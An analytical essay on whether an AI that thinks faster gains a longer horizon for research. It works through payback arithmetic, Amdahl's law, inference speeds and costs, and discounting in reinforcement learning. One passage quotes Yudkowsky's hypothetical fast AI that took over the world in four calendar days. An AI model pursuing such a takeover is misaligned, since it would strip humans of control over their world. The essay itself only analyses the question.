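# Subjective and calendar time: does faster thinking lengthen an AI's horizon for research?

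## Research as an investment, and what it means for an AI to think faster

Research is a form of investment because it takes time and effort now for a benefit that may come later. Suppose an AI has one year to make as many metal parts as it can, and parts made after that don't count. It can start at once on the machines it has, or it can first invent a better machine, making nothing in the meantime, and hope to make more parts in total by the end of the year. A human engineer in that position would often do best not to invent. But an AI might think a hundred times faster than the engineer, and it is not obvious whether that gives it a hundred years to work with or still only one. The deadline would hardly discourage research if the AI had a hundred years, but if it has only one, it may have no more reason to invent than the engineer has.

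In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the standard reason for expecting the AI to invent new technology. He argues that some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal, so very different agents are likely to share them, whether they ultimately want paperclips or the decimals of pi. Better technology is one of these aims because, at its simplest, it means getting more valued output from the same inputs. A software agent has a further reason to want it, since a more efficient algorithm would let it think faster on the hardware it already has.

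Bostrom treats acquiring better technology as a tradeoff, in which the benefits must be weighed against the effort of obtaining the technology, learning to use it and integrating it with whatever else is in use. An AI that has finished designing its better machine still has to install it, adjust the supply of metal and find out why the first hundred parts were defective, all within the same year. In a footnote, Bostrom also lists reasons why even an agent with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. One is that development might take more resources than the technology's use would justify, as would happen if the agent had "a very high discount rate that strongly discourages investment". (A discount rate is the rate at which an agent values a gain less the later it comes.) He applies the same reasoning to knowledge. An agent may prefer to have less of it when acquiring it takes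 time and effort, and information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing. For the AI making metal parts, a discovery on the day after the deadline would be worthless for that reason.

Discounting alone need not stop an agent from investing, as another of Bostrom's footnotes explains. Suppose an agent discounts the future exponentially while spreading through space, where the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth. Gains a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources needed to launch a probe then are discounted by the same factor, so the launch is still worthwhile. The discounts cancel because the launch and its gains are close together in time, both far in the future. In research, the resources are used first and the gains arrive gradually afterwards, so discounting reduces the gains more. A deadline is a greater obstacle,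 because it eliminates every gain after a certain date without discounting the resources used before it. An agent can therefore agree that better technology is useful and still rationally decline to develop any if it has too little time, and whether it does depends on whether time is measured subjectively or by the calendar.

### Two clocks

Calendar time is time measured by clocks in the outside world, and it is the same for every agent. Subjective time is how long a human would need to do the sequential thinking that an AI does in a given period of calendar time. The speedup, s, is subjective time divided by calendar time. At s = 100, an AI does 100 human years of sequential thinking in one calendar year, or a little over three months of it in a day.

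Subjective time here counts only thinking, so an AI that experiences nothing can still get through a hundred subjective years in a calendar year. The word "subjective" can mislead because it is also used for felt duration, which doesn't matter for research. Rethink Priorities' *Research summary*, an overview of work on animal minds, uses it in that second sense to discuss whether animals such as zebra finches experience a second as longer than people do. The evidence includes the rate at which a flickering light looks steady, which is around 60 flashes a second for people and 146 for some songbirds.

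A speedup alone also does not make the AI more intelligent. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent. If only the AI's speed changes, a capable person given enough years could also have had any idea it has.

Latency is the calendar time a project spends waiting for experiments, construction or other outside processes. Faster thinking alone does not shorten it. For example, a casting that takes a day to cool still takes a day when the AI thinks faster. The payback period is the calendar time from starting a project until its gains have covered its cost. The deadline is the calendar date after which further gains are worth nothing to the agent.

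Suppose the better machine takes two human years of design work and four months of trial builds, and doubles the output of parts once it runs. A human designer would still be designing it when the year ends, so the project could not make up its lost production in time. An AI at s = 100 finishes the design in about a week. The trial builds still take four months, so the project gives up a little over four months of production and needs about as long again at the doubled rate to make it up. The payback period is therefore roughly eight and a half months, which meets the deadline. If the AI were ten times faster again, the design would take less than a day, but the payback period would shrink by only about thirteen days because the trial builds would still take four months.

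### Faster thinking, more copies, longer hours

People who say that an AI would have "more time" than a human can mean that each copy thinks faster, that there are many copies, or only that the AI doesn't stop working at the end of the day. All three increase the amount of thinking done in a year, but they are not interchangeable.

A hundred copies of an AI running at human speed for a year do 100 human years of thinking, and so does one copy running at 100 times human speed over the same year. Only the fast copy can build each thought on the last for 100 subjective years. The slow copies can divide the work and share what they find, but no chain of reasoning among them can run longer than a year. The fast copy, by contrast, can do the slow copies' work by taking their tasks in turn.

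The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky built his account of time on this difference. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) defines time as an economic resource, "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Adding people does little to speed up such a sequence. How long these sequences are in AI research, which one might call its serial depth, is an empirical question.

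Yudkowsky's evidence that more thinkers are a poor substitute for more sequential thinking includes a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, though the team played far above the level of its best individual members, so the numbers did help. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which by his own account weakens the example considerably. The example also applies less to AI copies than to crowds, because a team member who had analyzed a position could only describe the result to others, whereas one AI might be able to transfer its skill or half-finished analysis directly to another. Yudkowsky argues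 more broadly that an extra decade does more for human science than extra scientists do, but he blames much of this on how people organize science, which may not apply to machines. He also admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. It seems safe to conclude that copies are an imperfect substitute for speed, and a worse one when more of the work has to be done in order.

In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) describes the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about emulations, which are human minds running as software. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. So 100 slow emulations need about as much computing power as one running 100 times as fast, but about 100 times the memory. A planner free to choose would therefore nearly always pick the fast one.

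Longer hours are the smallest of these advantages. A week has 168 hours, and a person with an ordinary job works about 40 of them, so an AI that thinks at human speed without stopping does about four times as much in a calendar week. The extra thinking is sequential, and the gain multiplies with any increase in speed, but it can happen only once because the AI is already working every hour of the week. Anyone quoting a speedup should state whether the comparison is with a person working ordinary hours or one working around the clock.

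Yudkowsky also argues from working hours that in most fields the limit is the researchers' own thinking. Most laboratories close at night, which he says would be unthinkable if instruments were the bottleneck, as they are in astronomy and high-energy physics, where every minute on the apparatus is booked. He concludes that researchers who did not sleep would speed up the lab. The argument has some force, but a lab closing at night is weak evidence that nothing in it is running. Cultures grow overnight and furnaces cool, and a scientist who has gone to bed may be waiting for them. A scientist who stayed awake and thought much faster would wait just as long.

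### How fast current models write

Language models write much faster than people do. They produce text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 news report, gives a speed of 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at about two and a half times that rate. People talk at about 150 words a minute, so the standard mode is about sixteen times as fast as speech. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, which is up to 14 times the standard rate and over 200 times as fast as speech. Smaller models are faster still. The chip company Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for one user of the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

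Writing tokens faster doesn't shorten a whole task by the same factor, so these figures don't establish that s is already about 200. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, reports a test by Cerebras, which supplies the chips for OpenAI's fast service. The test used GDP-Val, a set of tasks drawn from economically valuable office work. The fast version finished 5.6 times sooner than the standard one, with no loss of quality. If the model was writing at the full 14 times the standard rate, then about a ninth of the original working time went on something other than producing tokens, presumably running programs and handling files. That other work took up nearly two-thirds of the faster run, and even a model that wrote instantly would have finished less than nine times sooner. These were also desk tasks, which involved no waiting for anything to be cast or grown.

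The amount of work done per token also varies. One model may reach an answer in a few lines where another fills pages, and a person may think for an hour and write down a single equation. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, an independent ranking, used to report speed in tokens per second, and K2 Horizon 375B came second on that measure. By late 2026 it reported minutes per task instead. K2 Horizon then took 3.9 minutes per task, while Beam 1.0, which had the same intelligence score but had not been among the top four in tokens per second, took 1.9. Minutes per task is the better measure for research, though it still covers only tasks that a computer can finish by itself.

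Both measures leave out the time taken by steps that faster thinking does not shorten, such as restarting a computer. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent’s last 18 boots*, compares the Cerebras figure with an account by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, of tracking down a bug in the software that runs an Intel graphics chip. AI helped Torvalds with much of the work. The fix was one line, but finding it took 24 experimental patches and 18 restarts of the operating system.

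The new speeds also complicate the arithmetic about emulations, in which extra speed and extra copies take about the same amount of computation. Er explains that when a large model runs on ordinary graphics chips, most of the time goes to fetching its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, from separate memory over and over as it writes. Cerebras avoids this by keeping the weights on a chip the size of a dinner plate. Running more copies requires only more ordinary machines, but running a single copy much faster took a different kind of machine. For now, then, an AI developer can buy more copies more easily than more speed, and OpenAI at first offered the fast service only to selected customers.

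### Where the question came from

The idea that faster thinkers would speed up their own research is older than any of these systems. Chalmers traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a compact version that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Yudkowsky was then a teenager, and at seventeen, as he later recalled, he used to go around asking what happens when computers are doing the research. Computing speed was doubling about every two years, a trend that goes by the name of Moore's law. Suppose the two years are two years of the researchers' work, and suppose the researchers are now AIs running on the latest chips. Two years after AIs reach human level, their speed doubles. The next doubling takes them two subjective years again, but that is now one calendar year, and the one after takes six months. The intervals add up as

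2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4,

so speed would pass every finite level within four calendar years.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that a new generation of chips needs two years of thinking and nothing else. Suppose each generation also needs six months of factory work that cannot be sped up. The thinking time still shrinks toward zero, but the six months recur every time, so ten generations take at least five years and progress settles at one doubling every half year. That would be far faster than today's rate, but computer power would never become infinite at any finite date. Hanson (1996) soon questioned the assumption in a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky. He wrote that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that it would take a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

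Yudkowsky soon stopped defending the scenario as a forecast. In another mailing-list post, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified extending the doubling forever, or assuming that AIs would have the same abilities and doubling time as human engineers (Yudkowsky, 1998). He thought the scenario left out molecular manufacturing and gains in intelligence itself, and he expected events to move faster than it described.

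By 2013 Yudkowsky's reasons had changed. He wrote that he no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role, and that faster hardware would probably not be a key ongoing source of gains once AIs were improving themselves. He expected better algorithms to matter more. He also expected an AI to spread onto existing computers before waiting for a new generation of chips, because building chip factories is so slow that it amounts to an investment at a low rate of interest. The AI with its metal parts faces the same choice. However fast an AI thinks, the factory is a bad investment if something else yields a return sooner.

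He still thought it likely that some incredibly fast form of thinking would arrive at some stage. He imagined such a thinker complaining, in a way he warned was implausibly human, that taking over the world had needed only four calendar days, but that it had spent twenty thousand subjective years waiting for its custom-ordered proteins to arrive. Those figures imply a speedup of nearly two million, but the proteins still took four days.

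One answer is that an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people has close to a hundred years of research time in every calendar year, so even a short deadline leaves it ample time to invent something and profit from it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued for the other answer, that knowledge has to come from experiments and machines that run at the pace of the physical world, so the wait for a return on research still depends on calendar time, however fast the AI thinks.

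## How long research takes to pay back when only the thinking speeds up

Which of these answers is right depends on the project, and simple arithmetic can tell the projects apart. The model below is an illustration with made-up numbers and does not come from the literature.

Suppose a project needs W years of sequential thinking, measured at human speed. An AI with speedup s does that thinking in W/s calendar years. The project also requires L calendar years of waiting. If the AI does none of its thinking during the waits, it finishes after W/s + L calendar years. From then until the deadline, T, the invention brings in b per calendar year. The project uses C in resources, measured in the same units as the gains, whether dollars or metal parts.

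By the deadline the AI has used its invention for T − W/s − L years, so its net gain is

b(T − W/s − L) − C.

The project therefore pays only if

T > W/s + L + C/b.

The last term, C/b, is the recoupment time, which is how long the finished invention must run to replace the resources the project used. If a project uses up 600 parts and the invention adds 300 parts a year, the recoupment time is two years. The three terms make up the payback period, which is also the break-even deadline, since the project makes a net loss under any shorter deadline.

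Only the first of those terms contains s. As s grows, W/s shrinks toward zero and the break-even deadline falls toward L + C/b, so no speedup can bring the payback forward by more than W years. Going from human speed to ten times human speed removes 90% of the thinking time, and going from ten to a hundred times removes only another 9% of the original.

### Three projects

The table gives the break-even deadline for an algorithm, a device and a drug. All figures other than the speedups are in years.

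| Project | W | L | C/b | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 | s without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Device | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.04 | 2 |
| Drug | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 | 10.2 | 10.02 | 10 |

With five years left, a human should start only the algorithm, while an AI at s = 10 should start both the algorithm and the device. The drug isn't worth starting for either of them, or even for an AI that could do all its thinking instantly. With one year left, the human should start none of the three, but the AI at s = 10 can still benefit from starting the algorithm.

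The algorithm and the device need the same amount of thought, so they differ only in how long everything else takes. Thinking takes as long as everything else combined at s = 2 for the device and at s = 40 for the algorithm.

Mathematics and algorithm design come closest to the algorithm's row, because the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive checks can all be handled on a computer, as DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. One example there is the degree–diameter problem, which asks how many points a network can have if each point has at most a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and October 7, 2026, as AI-assisted systems for this kind of search arrived, the table gained 192 new records across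 80 of those versions. Nobody had to build or grow anything to check them. DeBardeleben expects time on instruments and rare specimens to stay scarce however abundant reasoning becomes, so a project that depends on those looks more like the device or the drug.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, the medical researchers Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) arrive at nearly the same formula. They divide the time for work that AI can speed up by an acceleration factor, then add the time for work that it can't. Their example is a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. If AI makes only the cognitive work 100 times faster, the project still takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. They get it down to 3.6 months by also assuming that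 robots do most of the laboratory work 25 times faster. Three of those months are taken up by biological processes, such as cell growth, that nothing in the example can speed up. The share of the project's time spent on these processes rises from 8% to 83%.

So L is not always fixed by nature. Better machinery can shorten nine of the twelve laboratory months, though faster thinking alone can't. The example also stops when the research is finished and leaves out the time needed to recoup the investment, so it understates how long an agent would have to wait for a net gain.

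It can be hard to tell whether part of a real project belongs in W or L. Hebenstreit and colleagues class the publication of results as cognitive work, which seems reasonable, since it consists of reading and writing. But they also cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on a review in each round. Nearly all of that time was waiting, which an author who thought a hundred times faster would not have shortened unless the reviewers had sped up too.

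### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the fashion for building large computers from many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in production runs were "housekeeping", which managed the data and apparently had to happen in order. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but doubted that anyone could cut it by two-thirds. With either reduction, the computer would run only five to seven times as fast, even if extra processors made everything else instantaneous.

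The 1967 paper contains no equations, and the formula that carries Amdahl's name came later. If a fraction f of a job speeds up by a factor s and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the job as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s),

which approaches 1/(1 − f) as s grows. In the payback model, f is the share of the payback period that a human would spend thinking, or W/(W + L + C/b). It is about 98% for the algorithm, two-thirds for the device and one-sixth for the drug. Unlimited speed would therefore make the algorithm pay back 41 times sooner and the device three times sooner. For the drug the factor is 1.2.

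Amdahl compared many processors with one fast one, and concluded that effort on parallel machines was wasted unless sequential speeds rose by nearly as much. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster already has the sequential speed that Amdahl wanted. It is still limited by the part of the job that isn't computation, which for payback includes the time the invention takes to earn back its cost. The drug would need two years to earn back its cost even if its trials took only a day.

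The slow part can also be a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, where the fixed share is the human's own thinking about whatever is new in the task. An AI that waits for someone to decide should count the wait as latency, even though the person spends it thinking.

A contributor to *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion about AI research, argues that an enormous speedup in one step can't fully make up for no speedup in another, since "a chain can't be as strong as its strongest link". The contributor allows that excellent choices of experiment could compensate for some of the slowness in running them.

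A better objection comes from computing practice. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, John Gustafson (1988) reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The serial share of three practical programs was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The measured speedups were all above 1,000. The formula applies to a problem of fixed size, but Gustafson pointed out that people rarely use a bigger machine to finish the same problem sooner. They run a finer simulation in about the same time as before. Since the serial part hardly grows with the size of the problem, it becomes a smaller share of the work.

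A fast AI could use its speed in the same way. During the device's year of trials, an AI at s = 100 could do the thinking for 25 more devices if it could get enough test equipment. It would then produce much more in the same time, but each device would still take at least two years to pay back. For an AI that can invent only devices, Gustafson's point therefore matters a great deal if the deadline is ten years away, but not at all if it is next year.

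### Rounds of thinking and testing

Few projects do all their thinking first and then wait once. An engineer usually designs something, tests it and redesigns it in light of the result. If there are n such rounds, each with w years of thinking and l years of waiting, the project takes

n(w/s + l)

years. The device might need ten rounds, with 0.4 years of thinking and 0.1 years of testing in each, which gives the same totals as before. At s = 100 the AI would think for a day and a half, wait five weeks for the result, and repeat this ten times. It would spend 96% of the project waiting. In subjective time, each test would take ten years.

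The algorithm's latency of zero is an idealization, because programs take time to run, and even short waits add up over many rounds. Suppose the work requires a thousand one-hour test runs, and the AI needs each result before it can write the next version. The runs take about six weeks in total. For a human who would spend four years on the algorithm, they would raise the payback period only from 4.1 years to 4.2. At s = 100, they would raise it from 0.14 years to 0.25, an increase of about 80%. Other projects that look like pure thought at human speed may also contain many small delays that become significant when thinking speeds up.

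An AI could save some time by planning its next test while the current one runs. Each round would then last as long as the thinking or the waiting, whichever is longer, rather than the sum of the two. This can save up to half the time when the two are about equal, but for the device at s = 100 it saves a day and a half out of more than five weeks. Using fewer rounds would save far more, if extra thought can make that possible.

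The formula so far assumes that the research succeeds. If a project succeeds with probability p and costs the same either way, its expected gain is pb a year and the recoupment time becomes C/(pb). A one-in-four chance of success raises the device's recoupment time from one year to four. The break-even deadline then can't fall below five years at any thinking speed, up from two. Faster thinking doesn't offset the risk of failure unless some of the extra thought goes into choosing projects more likely to work.

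### Inventions that improve thinking

The gains discussed so far depend on calendar time. A machine that makes 300 extra parts a year does so however fast its owner thinks. But an AI might instead invent a better way to think, such as a more efficient version of its own software, and the benefit would grow with the amount of thinking it does.

Suppose an AI spends one subjective year on an improvement that lets it get 25% more done in every subjective year afterwards. It gave up a year of other thinking to do this, and it needs four subjective years at the improved rate to make up for that. The payback period is therefore five subjective years. For a thinker at human speed, that is five calendar years. At s = 100, it is 18 days. Invention and recoupment both speed up with s, so the payback period keeps falling as s rises, with no floor. If the gains from the algorithm in the table also accrued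 per subjective year, its payback period at s = 100 would be 0.041 years, or 15 days, rather than 51.

Yudkowsky's scenario of ever-faster chips took this to the extreme by measuring both the work on each generation and its benefit in thinking time. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether the inhabitants of a computer-run society would even notice such an explosion if everything around them sped up uniformly. If their experiments, products and customers all ran on the same computers, an investment that took five years to pay back would still seem to them to take five years, though an outside clock would show 18 days. But Hutter also points out that factory machines would have to make the computers, so even this society would depend on something that ran on calendar time.

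How much an agent benefits from better thinking depends on what it wants. If it wants proofs or more decimals of pi, extra thinking produces them directly. An agent that wants metal parts has to use its better thinking to produce parts before the deadline, perhaps by designing another machine, which will need trial builds and take time to pay back. For this agent, an improvement to its thinking that pays back in 18 days may still be of no use if none of its later ideas can pay back in the time left.

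Improving an AI's thinking may also involve delays. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organization Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replace each employee. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding a better algorithm often requires large tests.

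Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines a world that runs on brain emulations, with an economy that doubles every few weeks. He writes that the emulations' speed "should not much increase growth", and he calls it a myth that the economy grows so quickly because they think so quickly. He bases the estimate of a few weeks partly on historical trends and partly on how long factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment. The main change in that world is that factories can turn out workers as fast as they turn out other capital.

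### What the speed costs

The model has also treated the cost C as the same at every speed. That isn't true when the cost is the production that an AI gives up while it works on the project, as it was for the AI making metal parts. If the AI gives up a parts a year during the project and gains b parts a year afterwards, then C = a(W/s + L), and the payback period is

(1 + a/b)(W/s + L).

The new machine doubled output, so a and b were equal, and the payback period was twice as long as the project and could not be shorter than eight months. In that case, faster thinking both finished the design sooner and shortened the time without production.

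A faster AI might cost more to run, which could lengthen the payback time. For brain emulations, Hanson expects hardware cost to be roughly proportional to speed, probably up to at least a million times human speed. Under that assumption, an emulation at s = 100 costs 100 times as much per day but needs only a hundredth of the days, so a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed and C doesn't change.

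*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book, explains why proportional cost might extend so far. Neurons send signals at 0.5 to 120 meters a second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, at least a million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits can switch ten billion times in about that long. If a program needed 10,000 of those cycles to work out whether one neuron should fire, the emulation would still run a million times faster than the brain. The chapter adds that the limit could be lower if energy or cooling were expensive.

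In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) analyzes how the cost of running a language model depends on its speed. Spreading a model over more chips makes it faster, because each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and this takes longer with more chips, so beyond a certain number, adding chips slows the model down. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, can reach at most 152 tokens a second on Nvidia's H100 chips, using 24 of them. Buying more H100s wouldn't raise this limit. Faster hardware can, such as Cerebras chips, and so can a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once.

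Prices also suggest that the cost of running a model rises more than in proportion to its speed. If the two were proportional, a token would cost the same in a fast mode as in a slow one. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it ran at 2.5 times the usual speed but cost six times as much per token, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, the fast mode cost twice as much, at $50 rather than $25 per million output tokens, according to the guide *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. Some of the difference may reflect what customers in a hurry will pay rather than what the extra speed costs to provide.

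Even a twofold premium for faster thinking can be too much for a project that consists mostly of waiting. Suppose thinking accounts for a tenth of the device's cost. Doubling the price of thinking then adds 0.1 years to the time needed to recoup that cost. At that price, an AI that goes from s = 10 to s = 25 saves 0.24 years of thinking, so the device pays back sooner. Going from s = 40 to s = 100 saves only 0.06 years, so the device takes longer to pay back than at the slower speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation similarly recommends the mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

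There is also the cost of hardware that stands idle. An AI that has to keep its fast computer for the whole project pays for it during the waits as well. Let k be the yearly cost of hardware that thinks at human speed. Even if cost is exactly proportional to speed, the bill is now kW for the thinking and ksL for the waiting, and the second part grows with s. The payback period is shortest at

s = √(Wb/(kL)),

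and gets longer again beyond it. If the device brings in 100 times as much each year as human-speed hardware costs, the best speedup is 20. At s = 100 the AI would save another 0.16 years of thinking, but the extra idle hardware would add 0.8 years to the recoupment time. It can avoid this by slowing down or doing other work while it waits. Hanson expects emulations to change speed by moving to different hardware, and a customer who pays for a language model by the token pays nothing between requests.

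### When the horizon really is longer

The break-even condition can also be written in subjective time, by multiplying both sides by s:

sT > W + s(L + C/b).

People who say that a fast AI has a longer horizon are thinking of the left side. At s = 100, an AI with one calendar year left has 100 subjective years, and it needs no more thinking than a human would. But its waits and its recoupment time are also 100 times as long in subjective time. The device's year of trials takes 100 subjective years, and earning back the cost takes another 100.

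"A longer horizon" is therefore exactly right when no part of the project runs on calendar time, which means that there is no latency and that gains arrive faster in proportion to thinking speed. The AI then faces the same choice as a human whose deadline is s times as far away, though it may not discount the future as that human would. The description is nearly right for a project like the algorithm, as long as L + C/b is small compared with both the thinking time W/s and the deadline.

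For other projects, it helps to ask how much thinking fits in before the deadline. That comes to

s(T − L − C/b)

subjective years. Faster thinking multiplies whatever calendar time is left over after the waiting and the recoupment. With three years to go, the device leaves one year for thinking. A human can't fit four years of design work into it, but an AI at s = 100 has room for a hundred. It really does have a longer horizon in that case, and could attempt a far more difficult design than any human could. With two years to go, nothing is left over, and multiplying nothing by a hundred or a million makes no difference. It is misleading to say that the AI has two hundred years in which to invent the device, because it would spend the first hundred waiting for trials and would need the second hundred to get its money back.

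The AI making metal parts was within this limit, but not by much. Its floor of eight months left four before the deadline. The design could use only two of those, because each day of design also meant losing a day of production. Two months at s = 100 is nearly 17 subjective years, far more than the design needed. If the trial builds had taken six months instead of four, the AI could at best have broken even, however fast it thought.

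## Whether a fast thinker is patient by its own clock or by the calendar

The payback model values a part made on the last day before the deadline as much as one made tomorrow. An agent that discounts the future would value the later part less, by an amount that depends on whether its discount rate applies to calendar years or subjective ones. Suppose an AI at s = 1,000 expects a gain one calendar year from now. If it discounts at 1% per calendar year, the gain is worth 0.99 of its full value today. If it discounts at 1% per subjective year, the gain is a thousand subjective years away and is worth about e^−10, or 0.00005, of its full value. In the second case, the AI is only as impatient per subjective year as a mildly impatient person, but it has almost no reason to work toward a gain that is a calendar year away.

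In general, a rate of ρ per subjective year is a rate of sρ per calendar year. Speed can therefore shorten an agent's horizon as well as lengthen it. To see the effect on research, suppose there is no deadline, the agent pays the whole cost C at the start, and the invention brings in b per calendar year forever. An agent that discounts by the calendar values those gains at

(b/ρ) e^(−ρ(W/s + L)),

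and one that discounts by subjective time values them at

(b/(sρ)) e^(−ρ(W + sL)).

Raising s increases the first value because the invention is ready sooner. It reduces the second because the wait lasts longer in subjective time and each subjective year brings less income. Finishing the thinking sooner on the calendar does not offset this, since the thinking takes W subjective years at any speed.

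The table applies both formulas to the algorithm and the device from the payback model, with ρ at 1%. It gives the value of the gains as a multiple of the cost, so a project is worth starting only if the figure is above 1.

| s | Algorithm, calendar discounting | Algorithm, subjective discounting | Device, calendar discounting | Device, subjective discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 961 | 961 | 95 | 95 |
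| 10 | 996 | 96 | 99 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.6 | 99 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.96 | 99 | 0.000004 |

Under subjective discounting, the device stops being worth its cost at a speedup of about 55. At s = 1,000, even the algorithm, which involves no waiting, is not quite worth its cost, because its gains still arrive by the calendar year. An invention that improves the AI's own thinking would not have this problem. If the algorithm's recoupment time and gains were both measured in subjective years, its figure would stay at 961 at every speed.

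A high discount rate doesn't put an agent off all future projects, however. Bostrom's example of the space probe showed that discounting shrinks a future cost as well as the future gain. He adds in passing that the two shrink alike only up to a constant factor, and for a fast thinker that factor can decide the matter. It is the discount over the gap between paying the cost and receiving the gain. If the gap is g calendar years and the agent discounts at r per calendar year, a gain G justifies a cost C only if

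G e^(−rg) > C,

whether the project starts today or in a hundred million years. Suppose a probe takes ten calendar years to bring anything in. At 1% per calendar year the factor is 0.90. At 1% per subjective year and s = 1,000 it is e^−100, which no plausible gain could make up for, and putting off the launch wouldn't help. But the same agent would gladly plan, ten years ahead, a project in which the gain follows an hour after the cost. An hour is about six weeks of its subjective time, and the discount over six weeks is a tenth of a percent. It would also have good reason to pay for equipment on delivery rather than in advance, since that moves the cost closer to the gain.

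### Discount factors and the length of a step

Researchers have met the same problem on a much smaller scale in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. It arises in programs that control robots and simulated bodies. The designer usually chooses a discount factor, γ, a little below 1, and a reward k steps in the future counts for γ^k of its value. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 100 seconds if each step lasts a second. If the designer makes the agent act every hundredth of a second and leaves γ at 0.99, the agent looks only one second ahead.

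Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call the number of steps algorithmic time and the seconds in the environment physical time. They note that an agent with a constant discount factor becomes "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps get shorter. To correct this, the designer chooses the factor for one second and raises it to the power of the step length in seconds. For steps of a hundredth of a second, 0.99 becomes 0.99^0.01, or about 0.9999. The agent then looks about 10,000 steps ahead, which is 100 seconds, the same as with one-second steps and a factor of 0.99. The designer also has to multiply each reward by the step length, so that the agent doesn't collect a hundred times as much by acting a hundred times as often.

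Even with the right discount factor, a fast agent may not learn to plan that far ahead. In Q-learning, a common method, the program estimates the value of each action it could take in each situation. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second changes very little, so the actions all have almost the same value, and small errors in the estimates can put them in the wrong order. Tallec and colleagues prove that the differences in value vanish as the steps approach zero length. In their experiments, standard methods did badly with very short steps even with the corrected factor. A method that learned the differences in value between actions, scaled up to allow for the step length, did about equally well over a wide range of step lengths.

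Steps can also be too long. An AI doing research might take a thousand steps to design a test, then a single step to run it and wait a month for the result. With a constant discount factor of 0.99 per step, the thousand design steps reduce the outcome to 0.00004 of its original value, and the month of waiting reduces it by only another 1%. Such an agent would be extremely impatient about thinking but would hardly mind waiting. Its discounting follows neither the calendar nor subjective time in the ordinary sense, because the step count stops while the agent waits.

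Raising the factor to the power of the step length makes the agent take account of how long each step lasts, but the usual formula starts discounting one step too late. It gives full weight to the first reward, which arrives only at the end of the first step, and discounts every later reward as though it came at the start of its step. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is harmless when all steps are equally long, because it inflates every total by the same proportion. When the lengths vary, it can change which option looks best. Suppose an agent with a factor of 0.99 per day can get 100 parts from a one-day step or 110 from a thirty-day step. The usual formula values these at 100 and 110, so the agent chooses the thirty-day step. De Asis and Sutton correct this by starting the discount one step sooner, which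 gives 99 and 81. In tests on a simulated robot arm with irregular delays between steps, the corrected version never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did much better.

Designers who notice these problems can fix them. But an AI could come out of training short-sighted by the calendar because somebody made it faster and left a numerical setting unchanged, without anyone deciding that it should care less about next week.

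### Where the impatience comes from

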